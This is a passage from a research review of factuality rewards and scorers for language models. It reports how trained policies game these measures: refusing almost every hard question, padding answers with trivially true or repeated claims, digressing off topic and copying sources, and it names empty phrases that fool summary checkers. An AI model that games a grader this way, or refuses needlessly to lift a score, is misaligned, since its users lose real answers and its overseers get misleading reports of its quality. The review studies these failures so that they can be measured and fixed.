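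On the middle part alone, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if it answers and 1 if it refuses. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 2/3, as Amatya and colleagues note. They describe the third part as given only to wrong answers, which would reduce the penalty. If half the claims in the reasoning were supported, a wrong answer would lose 0.5 points instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 0.6.

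Ren and colleagues tested their models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that small models mostly get wrong. The share of wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, which they present as a reduction in hallucination. But refusals rose by the same amount, from 20.3% to 40.7%. That leaves about 1.7% correct, or five of the 300 questions, both before and after training.

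Their ablation trained the model with parts of the reward removed. With the format reward alone, 74.0% of answers were wrong. Adding the check on the reasoning raised this to 80.7%, while adding the reward for the final answer (including the +1 for refusing) lowered it to 60.7%. With the full reward but −1 for refusing, 78.7% were wrong. Differences of a few points mean little with 300 questions and one run per setting, but these results suggest that the drop in wrong answers on SimpleQA depended on rewarding refusals rather than on checking facts in the reasoning.

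Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, in line with the published gain. The score is the percentage correct among answered questions, so refusals drop out of the denominator:

| | Original model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered | 449 | 35 |
| Answered correctly | 9 | 2 |
| Score | 2.00 | 5.71 |

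One more lucky guess would have raised KnowRL's score by almost 3 points. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which helps users who would have believed them, and refusing nearly all such questions is sensible for a model that gets 2% of them right. But the score suggests that the model's knowledge nearly tripled, when it actually gave fewer correct answers than before.

The incentive to refuse can also lead a policy to refuse almost every question. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five KnowRL runs, the policy ended up refusing 97 to 100% of the training questions. In the other run, which used the paper's learning rate after a preliminary round of fine-tuning, refusals stayed near 0.2%. So the reward favors refusing everything on hard questions, but whether the policy learns to do so depends on the training settings.

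Other methods' scores also depend on which answers are counted. When Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with FLAME, its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 questions fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%, because it declined 85.1% of them, up from 81.2%. For long-form answers, the score depends on how answers with no claims are treated. FAITH's precision on one set of general instructions is 0.10 if such answers count as zero and 0.78 if they are excluded.

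### TruthRL and the price of "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when the model is more likely right than wrong. The paper's main metric, called truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the average reward multiplied by 100, so the training raises the metric directly.

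Their results are better than KnowRL's, because some wrong answers became correct ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and gave it retrieved documents to read. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose by 16.3 points. Without the documents, wrong answers fell further, from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 40.1% to 38.7%, so the whole net improvement came from abstaining.

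Much of this abstaining seems appropriate. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions with a different reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (1 + a)/2. The last column in the table below scores these three versions on the alternative metric Wei and colleagues define, which gives half a point for an abstention. Their paper doesn't report these scores.

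| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong | With half a point per abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

As the arithmetic predicts, the policies abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they judge this with a metric that also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which differs between a trivia question and a question about drug doses.

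A hallucination rate can be badly misleading on its own, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. One of TruthRL's baselines is R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that neither method had trained on, the R-Tuning model had the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 6.4%, compared with 12.7% for TruthRL and 16.3% for the untrained model. But it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, while the untrained model solved 83.0%.

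### When the vaguer answer is the honest one

A vaguer answer is sometimes better, however. If a model has only approximate information about when someone was born, "in the 1940s" is a better answer than an invented date or no answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives a well-known example. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard produced the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken pictures of such planets, and an answer limited to that fact would have been both true and informative.

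Some scorers penalise vague answers too heavily. A grader that compares a short answer with a reference may reject a correct decade because the reference gives a year. For this reason, *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) uses metrics that don't penalise generality. It rewrites an answer into a series of progressively less precise claims and picks the level of precision that meets a chosen guarantee of factuality. Such metrics are reasonable when the goal is a guarantee, but they would be poor training rewards without a separate incentive to be specific.

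Goren and colleagues call their own approach selective abstraction. It edits an answer after the model has written it, and doesn't involve training:

1. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each version.
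3. The procedure keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.
4. The model joins the selected claims into a new text.

The information lost by editing an answer can be measured by counting how many entities fit each claim. A claim's information is 1 − log(number of entities that fit) / log(number of all entities of that type). Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists about 12.4 million people, 20,313 of whom were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" gets 0.39, "born in England" gets 0.28, and "is a person" gets 0. Coverage is the information in the edited answer divided by the information in the original, and risk is the share of claims that a Wikipedia search doesn't support.

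Coverage measures the loss of information that F1@K misses. Suppose each of the ten claims in the worked example carries as much information as "born in London", and blurring reduces the uncertain five to the level of "born in England". Coverage is then about 85% for the blurred answer and 50% for the answer that omits those five. Blurring still scores higher than omission, as it should, but it no longer beats the original on every measure.

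Raising the confidence threshold lowers both risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Goren and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average error rate across levels of retained information. Selective abstraction reduced this area by 21% on average for biographies and 13% for LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, compared with deleting uncertain claims. The improvement appeared in all five models tested. Selective abstraction had a smaller advantage, 7% and 8%, over the closest competing method, which simply asked the model to revise each uncertain claim.

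The edited texts show that making an answer more reliable can remove useful detail. One answer described the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign in which people poured iced water over their heads. Over half of its claims lacked support. Editing at the strictest threshold cut the unsupported share to 26% but left only about half the information. The edited text included the statement that "Beyoncé joined an online activity", which is accurate but too vague for most readers to want. If a claim-level scorer extracted that statement, it would give it as much credit as a claim naming the campaign and the year.

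Goren and colleagues therefore also tested usefulness. In a blind comparison, three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 pairs of original and edited answers. The majority verdict favoured the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with that verdict on 25. For the four open-weight models, the edited answers won 55 pairs and lost 9. But for GPT-5.2, which had the lowest error rates of the five, they won 3 and lost 12, often because the original was just as correct and more detailed. GPT-5.2 accounted for only 20 pairs, but it makes sense that a model that makes few errors gains little from vagueness. Such editing may well become less useful as models improve.

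A model can also keep the precise claim and attach its confidence to it. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to do this, filter out low-confidence claims, and print the confidence beside each claim that remains. Their reward gives +0.4 for a correct claim and −0.6 for an incorrect one, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The printed confidence must be accurate to help readers, but on biographies it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 19 points, compared with 12 for the original model. The reward also still favours making claims vaguer. In the worked example, it gives 1.25 for the answer as written, 1.75 with the uncertain claims left out and 3.5 with them made vaguer. Checks for relevance and verifiability limit how far the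 model can exploit this, but neither measures whether a claim is as specific as it could be.

### Telling the two kinds of vagueness apart

Vagueness is honest when the model is vague only where a precise claim would probably be wrong, and no vaguer than it needs to be. Selective abstraction aims for this by keeping the most specific version of a claim that passes the confidence threshold, but it depends on the model's stated confidence being accurate.

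A count-based score puts no such limit on the vagueness a model learns. If the model in the worked example also makes its five safe claims vaguer, so that each is 99% rather than 95% likely to be correct, F1@20 rises from 0.633 to 0.647. The reader, however, loses five precise facts that the model almost certainly had right.

One way to test whether training teaches a model to withhold what it knows is to sample it many times before training and collect the questions on which it gives the same correct date almost every time. After training, it should still give those dates, not just the decade. R-Tuning's result on GSM8K shows the kind of failure such a test would detect, with the model abstaining instead of giving a vaguer answer.

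*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) has one of the few direct measurements of specificity before and after factuality training. Two annotators rated the level of detail in biographies from a trained Mistral model, ignoring whether the details were true. They used a three-point scale from 0 to 2, with 1 for a vague or disfluent answer and 2 for a detailed one. The average was 0.95, or 1.145 without the 17 abstentions, and both annotators gave at least a 1 to 71% of the biographies. The paper concludes that the biographies were "more vague overall" than the baseline's, which were always quite detailed, but adds that vagueness isn't necessarily bad. This is a small test of one model, and it doesn't separate vagueness about uncertain facts from vagueness about known ones. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains models to meet a requested level of factuality and compares how much information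 different methods give at each level, which is closer to what readers need.

Most papers on long answers rely on the number of supported claims instead. Chen and colleagues call this number the "detail level", although an answer that gives only the decade for each of ten events has the same detail level as one that gives the ten exact dates.

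## How can adding true but useless statements raise the score?

Padding an answer with true but useless statements removes no errors, whereas leaving out uncertain claims or making them vaguer removes some. For the earlier answer, in which six of ten claims were supported, the table compares correcting the mistakes with adding ten trivially true statements, such as that the person exists, breathes and has a name.

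| Version of the answer | S | T | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All four errors corrected | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ten trivial statements added | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The padding raises precision as much as correcting two of the four errors would. On F1@20, the padded answer scores higher than the fully corrected one, because the corrected answer has only 10 of the 20 supported claims needed for full recall. Recall at K, which is meant to discourage short answers, therefore increases the reward for padding. Padding still raises the score after the answer reaches 20 supported claims. With twenty trivial statements, F1@20 is 0.93, although all four errors remain.

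Every label in this example is correct, so this is purely a metric gap.

### Models trained to write padding

Jiang and colleagues tested how much padding could raise the scores that real factuality scorers give. For each of five people, they wrote two useless biographies by hand. One listed things that are true of almost anyone, such as that the footballer Adil Rami exists, can move and has achieved something. The other repeated an easy fact, so Rami's said in twenty sentences that he plays football. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then wrote similar texts about many other people. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B itself and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these texts. The fine-tuned models then produced padding in response to an ordinary request for a biography.

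Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for its uninformative ones and 78.0% for its repetitive ones. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, 28 points above Mistral's normal ones, but its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition helps only if the model can first generate a true fact about the person. A wrong nationality stated in twenty wordings counts as twenty unsupported claims.

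SAFE showed the same pattern. The share of supported claims in Mistral's biographies rose from 61.7% to 84.8% with uninformative text and to 80.6% with repetition. SAFE's relevance check didn't prevent this, presumably because the statement that Adil Rami exists is about Adil Rami.

A second experiment combined padding with deliberate errors. Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from normal answers and had GPT-3.5 falsify each with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the claims into a readable text, and the fine-tuned models supplied extra sentences to add at the end. With enough padding, the corrupted texts scored higher on FActScore than the clean originals. The team reports that fewer than ten added sentences were enough.

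### How CORE filters the claims

CORE is the repair that Jiang and colleagues propose. It sits between extraction and verification and decides which claims count:

1. A small entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, checks each claim against the sentence it came from.
2. The same kind of model compares the claims in pairs. If either claim in a pair follows from the other, only one of them may stay.
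3. Each claim gets a weight for how surprising it is, given a list of obvious facts. For biographies the list has nine entries, among them that the person exists, breathes and is famous. The weight is −log P, where P is the claim's probability given whichever obvious fact makes it most likely.
4. Subtracting a small constant makes the weight negative for any claim that an obvious fact already implies.
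5. An integer programme selects the set of claims with the largest total weight. Each claim is either in or out, the pair rule holds, and a minimum share of the selected claims must follow from their source sentences.
6. The verifier checks only the selected claims, and the score is the share it finds supported.

Step 5 maximises Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of claim i and xᵢ is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it is removed. The pair rule is xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever one of two claims implies the other, so at most one of them stays. If the whole procedure works on the padded answer above, it removes the ten trivial statements and precision returns to 0.6.

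The weights matter most when claims overlap. A sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield the claims that he was a pilot, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The programme can keep only one of these, and if all claims had equal weight, it could just as well keep "was a pilot". If instead the model gives a 1% chance that a person is a pilot and a 0.001% chance that the full statement is true of them, the weights are 4.6 and 11.5, and the programme keeps the full statement.

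The weighting also blocks a way of hedging. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and tails. A scorer that splits this statement into two claims would rate it half right. CORE keeps the combined claim, because its probability is lower than the product of the two parts' probabilities, and gives the statement a score of 0.

But the weights only determine which claims count, so a vague claim that passes the filter still gets full credit. A true and surprising fact about a different person would also pass. To filter out such facts, CORE has an optional setting that gives zero weight to any claim whose source sentence a language model judges irrelevant.

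The table shows the percentage of supported claims before and after filtering.

| Topic and scorer | Mistral-7B, normal | Mistral-7B, uninformative | Mistral-7B, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.4 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 |
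| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 |

After filtering, normal text scores above padded text in every row. In the experiment with corrupted facts, the filtered score stayed fairly stable as the padding grew and never passed the clean text's score. However, filtering also lowered the score of normal medical answers by 12 points.

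This was a favourable test for CORE, though. Jiang and colleagues trained the models to produce the two kinds of padding that CORE removes, and their list of obvious facts closely resembles their handwritten examples. Both mention existing, breathing, having abilities and having somebody know the person. A policy that padded with less predictable trivia might do better against it. They acknowledge that CORE can't guard against every form of gaming and that it depends on the accuracy of its entailment models. (Swapping one entailment model for another hardly changed the scores of Mistral's normal biographies, with correlations of 0.98 or more.)

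### Dilution in ordinary answers

On ordinary text, the filter makes little difference to the score. *DnDScore* (2024), which shares authors with CORE, applied it to biographies by twelve language models. The average number of claims fell from 43.5 to 24.0, but FActScore fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Much of the redundancy comes from extractors splitting one sentence into overlapping claims, and it seems to affect supported and unsupported claims about equally. This may be one reason why the usual validations, which used ordinary outputs, missed the problem. The filter also missed some duplicates. In a biography of Dr. Dre, it kept several claims that all amounted to saying he was a rapper.

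Correct background can hide an important error even when nobody has padded the answer. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then falsify the most important piece of information in each answer and leave the rest nearly unchanged. One altered answer calls Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. On questions with one right answer, this lowered FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%.

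The average answer to such a question contained 22 claims. GPT-4o labelled only about four of them vital to the question and about ten less important. When Wanner and colleagues calculated precision claim by claim from the start of the text, the altered answers' precision began at around 60% and rose as the background accumulated. Counting only the vital claims made the error much more visible, as the score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. The improvement was small for biographies and other open-ended questions, because there is no agreed ranking of what matters in a person's life.

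### Sentences with no content at all

Some scorers reward text that makes no claim about the subject. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six scorers that rate a summary's consistency with its source document from 0 to 1. They found that word pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses" were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and they combined these two into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document.

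On four of the six scorers, either phrase on its own scored over 0.2 higher, on average, than the real summaries. The four were SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment model, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models built or trained for the task. Appending a phrase to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. Scores rose about as much when people corrected a summary's factual errors, and often rose less when a stronger model such as GPT-4 replaced a weaker one as the summariser. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, appending the fragment to a claim that water has "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49.

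These are checker errors, because the scorer treats an empty phrase as evidence of consistency. In a test closer to ordinary padding, Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4o-mini add an irrelevant sentence from the source to each faulty summary. On most scorers, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Both tricks didn't meaningfully raise scores on QuestEval, an older scorer that generates and answers questions, but real corrections didn't either.

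The sixth scorer, GPT-4o-mini with a simple grading prompt, did best. The empty phrases barely moved its scores, and it consistently scored corrected summaries higher. It did worse when the source contradicted what it had learned in training. The test paired each altered Wikipedia article with one summary that matched the altered text and another that was true in the real world but unsupported by that text. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate.

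Three per cent is a low rate, and most source documents aren't deliberately false. But new or corrected information can also contradict what a judge has learned, which may lead it to mark down a well-supported claim. A judge grader is still a reasonable independent check on a claim-level score that padding might have inflated.

Ramprasad and Wallace concede that their phrases produce unusual inputs, which the scorers' designers may never have considered. This limitation is less serious for training rewards, because optimisation can push a policy towards unusual outputs.

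### Does training find the trick?

The two sets of gaming experiments show that useless answers can get high scores, but not that a policy in training will arrive at them. People wrote the useless biographies that Jiang's models learned to imitate and chose the phrases that Ramprasad and Wallace appended. No model in either study received a reward for a high score.

A policy can learn padding by itself only if it already produces some during training. A competent model will hardly ever write that Adil Rami exists, and training can't reinforce that sentence if it appears in none of the sampled biographies. Milder padding is much more common. If two sampled answers contain the same errors but one has two more sentences of safe background, the longer one scores higher and training favours it. Limits on how far the policy may drift from the original model slow this down, and other terms in the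 reward can too.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured empty sentences before and after training with a related reward. Their models answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported by those passages. The checker is a larger model related to the MiniCheck model that Ramprasad and Wallace fooled. They call a sentence empty, or "vacuous", if the checker finds it supported by the question alone. For example, if someone asks about a song, the statement that the song was released is vacuous.

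| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Text copied from the passages | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 6.1% | 38.8% | 74 |
| GRPO | 18.1% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 14 |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 28.5% | 14.7% | 39.2% | 60 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 67.4% | 64.5% | 11.8% | 37 |

Under plain GRPO, the share of vacuous sentences fell slightly because the policy could get a high reward more easily by copying from the passages. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the vacuous share tripled. They interpret this as the policy switching from one shortcut to another. But in all four rows the vacuous share rises and falls with the refusal rate, so the checker may be counting many refusals as vacuous sentences. The results still show the policy giving up useful content for a higher score, but they are weaker evidence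 that it learned to pad its answers with trivial facts.

Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained for precision alone and saw responses drift off topic. This differs slightly from the padding in Jiang's experiments, because a fact about the wrong subject can be specific, surprising and true.

### What later work has adopted

Parts of CORE's approach have since appeared in training rewards. Pham and colleagues cite CORE on how trivial claims inflate scores, and their own reward gives no credit to vacuous, copied or unsupported sentences. It uses the question instead of a list of obvious facts. But it doesn't check for repetition, so a supported sentence could earn credit again if reworded.

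*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model, uses the term "Redundancy-Induced Dilution" for cases where a model lowers its measured hallucination rate by adding correct statements of little value. To deal with repetition, its reward groups claims with similar meanings and counts one from each group. It then weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, which is meant to penalize errors in core statements more than errors in marginal ones.

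This weighting probably does little to discourage padding with trivial facts. A sentence that states only one trivial fact matches the claim extracted from it almost perfectly, so the claim gets nearly full weight. Ten different trivial statements could still halve the measured hallucination rate in the worked example, from 4/10 to 4/20. A separate reward for meeting medical criteria gives some protection against padding. The factuality penalty reaches full strength only when that reward is high, so padding that makes the advice worse should gain little.

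Other work replaces the quota K with a list of what a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts reference facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures how many of the important ones an answer covers. *MAD-Fact* (2025) builds its list from the answers of several strong models and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. With such a list, ten statements that someone exists no longer each count towards recall. Padding can still raise precision if the scorer counts every supported claim in the answer.

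The established scorers have changed less. *DnDScore* recommends filtering claims with CORE before verification. Wanner and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote CORE, describe it in their 2025 paper but use FActScore without it. Amatya and colleagues found in 2026 that VeriScore still credits irrelevant and repeated claims.

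## What happens when reinforcement learning pushes on a factuality score, and do redesigned rewards help?

Jiang and colleagues had to write their padding by hand before a model could imitate it. In online reinforcement learning, a policy can find such shortcuts by trial and error. The best-documented case is FactGRPO, which Chen and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length before answering and published results for five versions of the reward.

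### FactGRPO's three-part reward

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. For any other answer,

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 if it doesn't. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that this also favours longer answers at equal precision. One supported claim out of one earns 0.5, ten out of ten earn 0.91, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98.

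The second term rewards detail. A model can reach perfect precision far more easily with one safe fact than with fifty, and Chen and colleagues found that policies learned to write much shorter answers when precision was the only reward. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. With λ at 0.1, going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds about 0.07 to the reward.

The third term, J, is meant to keep answers relevant. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. That answer has high precision and plenty of detail, so the first two terms both reward it. To compute J, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B writes its own answer to the question, compares it with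 the policy's answer, and picks the better one.

With μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds about as much reward as ten points of precision. Suppose the digressive answer about Wildes contains 30 claims, all supported, while an answer that stays on topic contains ten, seven of them supported. Without the detail term, the digressive answer earns 30/31 = 0.97, and the relevant one earns 7/11 = 0.64, or 0.74 if the judge prefers it. So the relevance term can only change the ranking of answers whose precision is already fairly close.

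### The best factuality score came with the worst win rate

The table gives averages over six question sets. VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model, whose win rate is 50% by definition.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
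| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, as measured by VeriScore, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term to the reward raised precision and the number of supported claims further. The resulting model had the highest factuality score, but the win rate against the untrained model fell to 36.9%.

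On closer inspection, Chen and colleagues found that general statements, which were correct but less relevant to the question, had inflated both numbers. The counts fit this explanation. The detail term added 8.3 supported claims per answer and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so roughly 95% of the added claims were supported, compared with about 70% of claims without the term. A small model probably found so many safe claims in general background.

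Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The model still made half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model. Chen and colleagues present this version as their main model, so their headline result comes from a reward that doesn't use the detail term. With more weight on detail, the number of supported claims rose to 44.2, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

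Part of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised precision from 45.0 to 55.9 before reinforcement learning began, while cutting supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Results on individual question sets also differed from the averages. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, the main model's precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8, the largest gain of the six sets, but its win rate was the lowest, at 47.1%.

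A comparison with DPO shows that precision is a poor guide to an answer's other qualities. Chen and colleagues built DPO pairs from ten answers to each question, choosing the two furthest apart in precision. The gap had to exceed 10 points, and the answers could differ in length by no more than 10%. They matched lengths because more precise answers tend to be shorter, and DPO would otherwise teach the model to write less. The matching seems to have worked, since the trained model averaged 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than the untrained one. Its precision was 67.8, almost the same as FactGRPO's 68.1, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

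Chen and colleagues credit both the fuller reward and online training for FactGRPO's better win rate. Their ablation allows a rough separation of the two. The DPO pairs ignored relevance, so DPO is most comparable to online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. On that comparison, online training accounts for about 6 of the 16.6 points between DPO and the main model, and the relevance term for about 11.

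Some of the improvement looks real, judging by the answers. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists and gave a made-up number of emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's address. But it gave the address and the founding year twice, and noted that Bellevue, like many hospitals, had responded to the Covid-19 pandemic.

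### The same trade-off in other experiments

Other teams have trained models on a factuality signal alone, usually as a baseline for their own method. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different team from FactGRPO's, used VeriScore as the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, the KLCF paper, includes a model trained mainly on FActScore. *From Refuse to Richness* rewarded an answer only if every factual sentence in it was supported. All three papers used GPT-4.1 to judge quality.

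| Experiment | Model | Factuality before and after | Quality according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore reward (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims: 61.9% → 40.6% | AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions: 54.7 → 42.2 |
| FActScore reward (KLCF) | 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen | FActScore: 48.7% → 57.6% | Wins 29.6% of comparisons with its starting model |
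| Full-support reward (*From Refuse to Richness*) | Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers: 21.4% → 41.2% | Creative-writing win rate: 20.8% → 10.8% |

This is fairly strong evidence that the trade-off isn't specific to FactGRPO's setup. A judge that favors long answers could produce some of it, but probably not all, because the AlpacaEval score corrects for length. And in the KLCF experiment, answers from the model trained on FActScore contained about as many supported facts on LongFact as before (recall at 64 went from 0.403 to 0.406), but still lost 70% of the comparisons.

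The loss also seems to grow the more strongly training optimizes the score. In the KLCF experiments, using FActScore to choose DPO pairs instead raised it by 4.3 points rather than 8.9, and the model won 47.2% of its comparisons.

### How independent FactGRPO's checks are

Chen and colleagues took more care than most teams to separate training from evaluation. During training, their fast version of VeriScore used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims. They evaluated with the original VeriScore, which uses two smaller models fine-tuned for those tasks. A policy that had only learned the quirks of the training verifier should therefore have gained less in the evaluation.

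This does little about metric gaps, because both versions count a supported claim whether or not it answers the question. A supported digression on immigration law, for example, scores well on either. In Amatya and colleagues' reduced-budget rerun of FactGRPO, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Some checker errors can also carry over, because both verifiers are Llama 3 models and, if the search results repeat a falsehood, both will receive it.

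The separation of the judges is more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B compared responses in training, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compared them in the evaluation with a different prompt. A superficial habit that won over the small judge wouldn't necessarily have raised the win rate under GPT-4o. But both judges compared the trained model's responses with those of the same untrained model, and in the last three rows of the table, beating that model was part of the reward. The win rate is therefore a more independent check for the two rewards that left the judge out, and those are the two whose win rates fell below 44%. The 54.4% win rate is partly a result of training for it. It also measures general quality rather than truth, so it can't confirm that hallucinations fell by 23 points.

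Chen and colleagues say their study lacks human validation of the claims because of the cost, and they warn that training against one verification system may bias a model towards that system's quirks.

### Rewards that a single error cancels

Every reward so far except full support gives partial credit, which lets a model raise its reward by padding its answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues remove partial credit. Their reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds one. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer at once without splitting it into claims.

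Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an answer has five claims that are 95% likely to be true and five that are 50% likely. If the claims are independent and the verifier catches every false one, the answer has about a 2% chance of earning the reward. Adding ten trivially true statements doesn't change that chance, so padding no longer helps. But making the five uncertain claims vaguer raises the chance to 60%, leaving them out raises it to 77%, and saying nothing raises it to 100%. The verifier's instructions specify that omitting information is not an error. Only a penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the policy from learning to say nothing.

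The results are better than this arithmetic might suggest:

| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 because the model dropped about three quarters of its unsupported claims, while the number of supported ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to abstain 55% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. It hadn't lost any knowledge, since it got 20.6% right when Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to guess anyway, compared with 20.2% before training.

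But success depends on the drift penalty. In one of their tests, a weak penalty led to very short, uninformative answers that avoided errors but lowered the AlpacaEval score. Tripling the penalty fixed this. They also stopped training if any of their general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so the same benchmarks helped select the models they were later used to evaluate.

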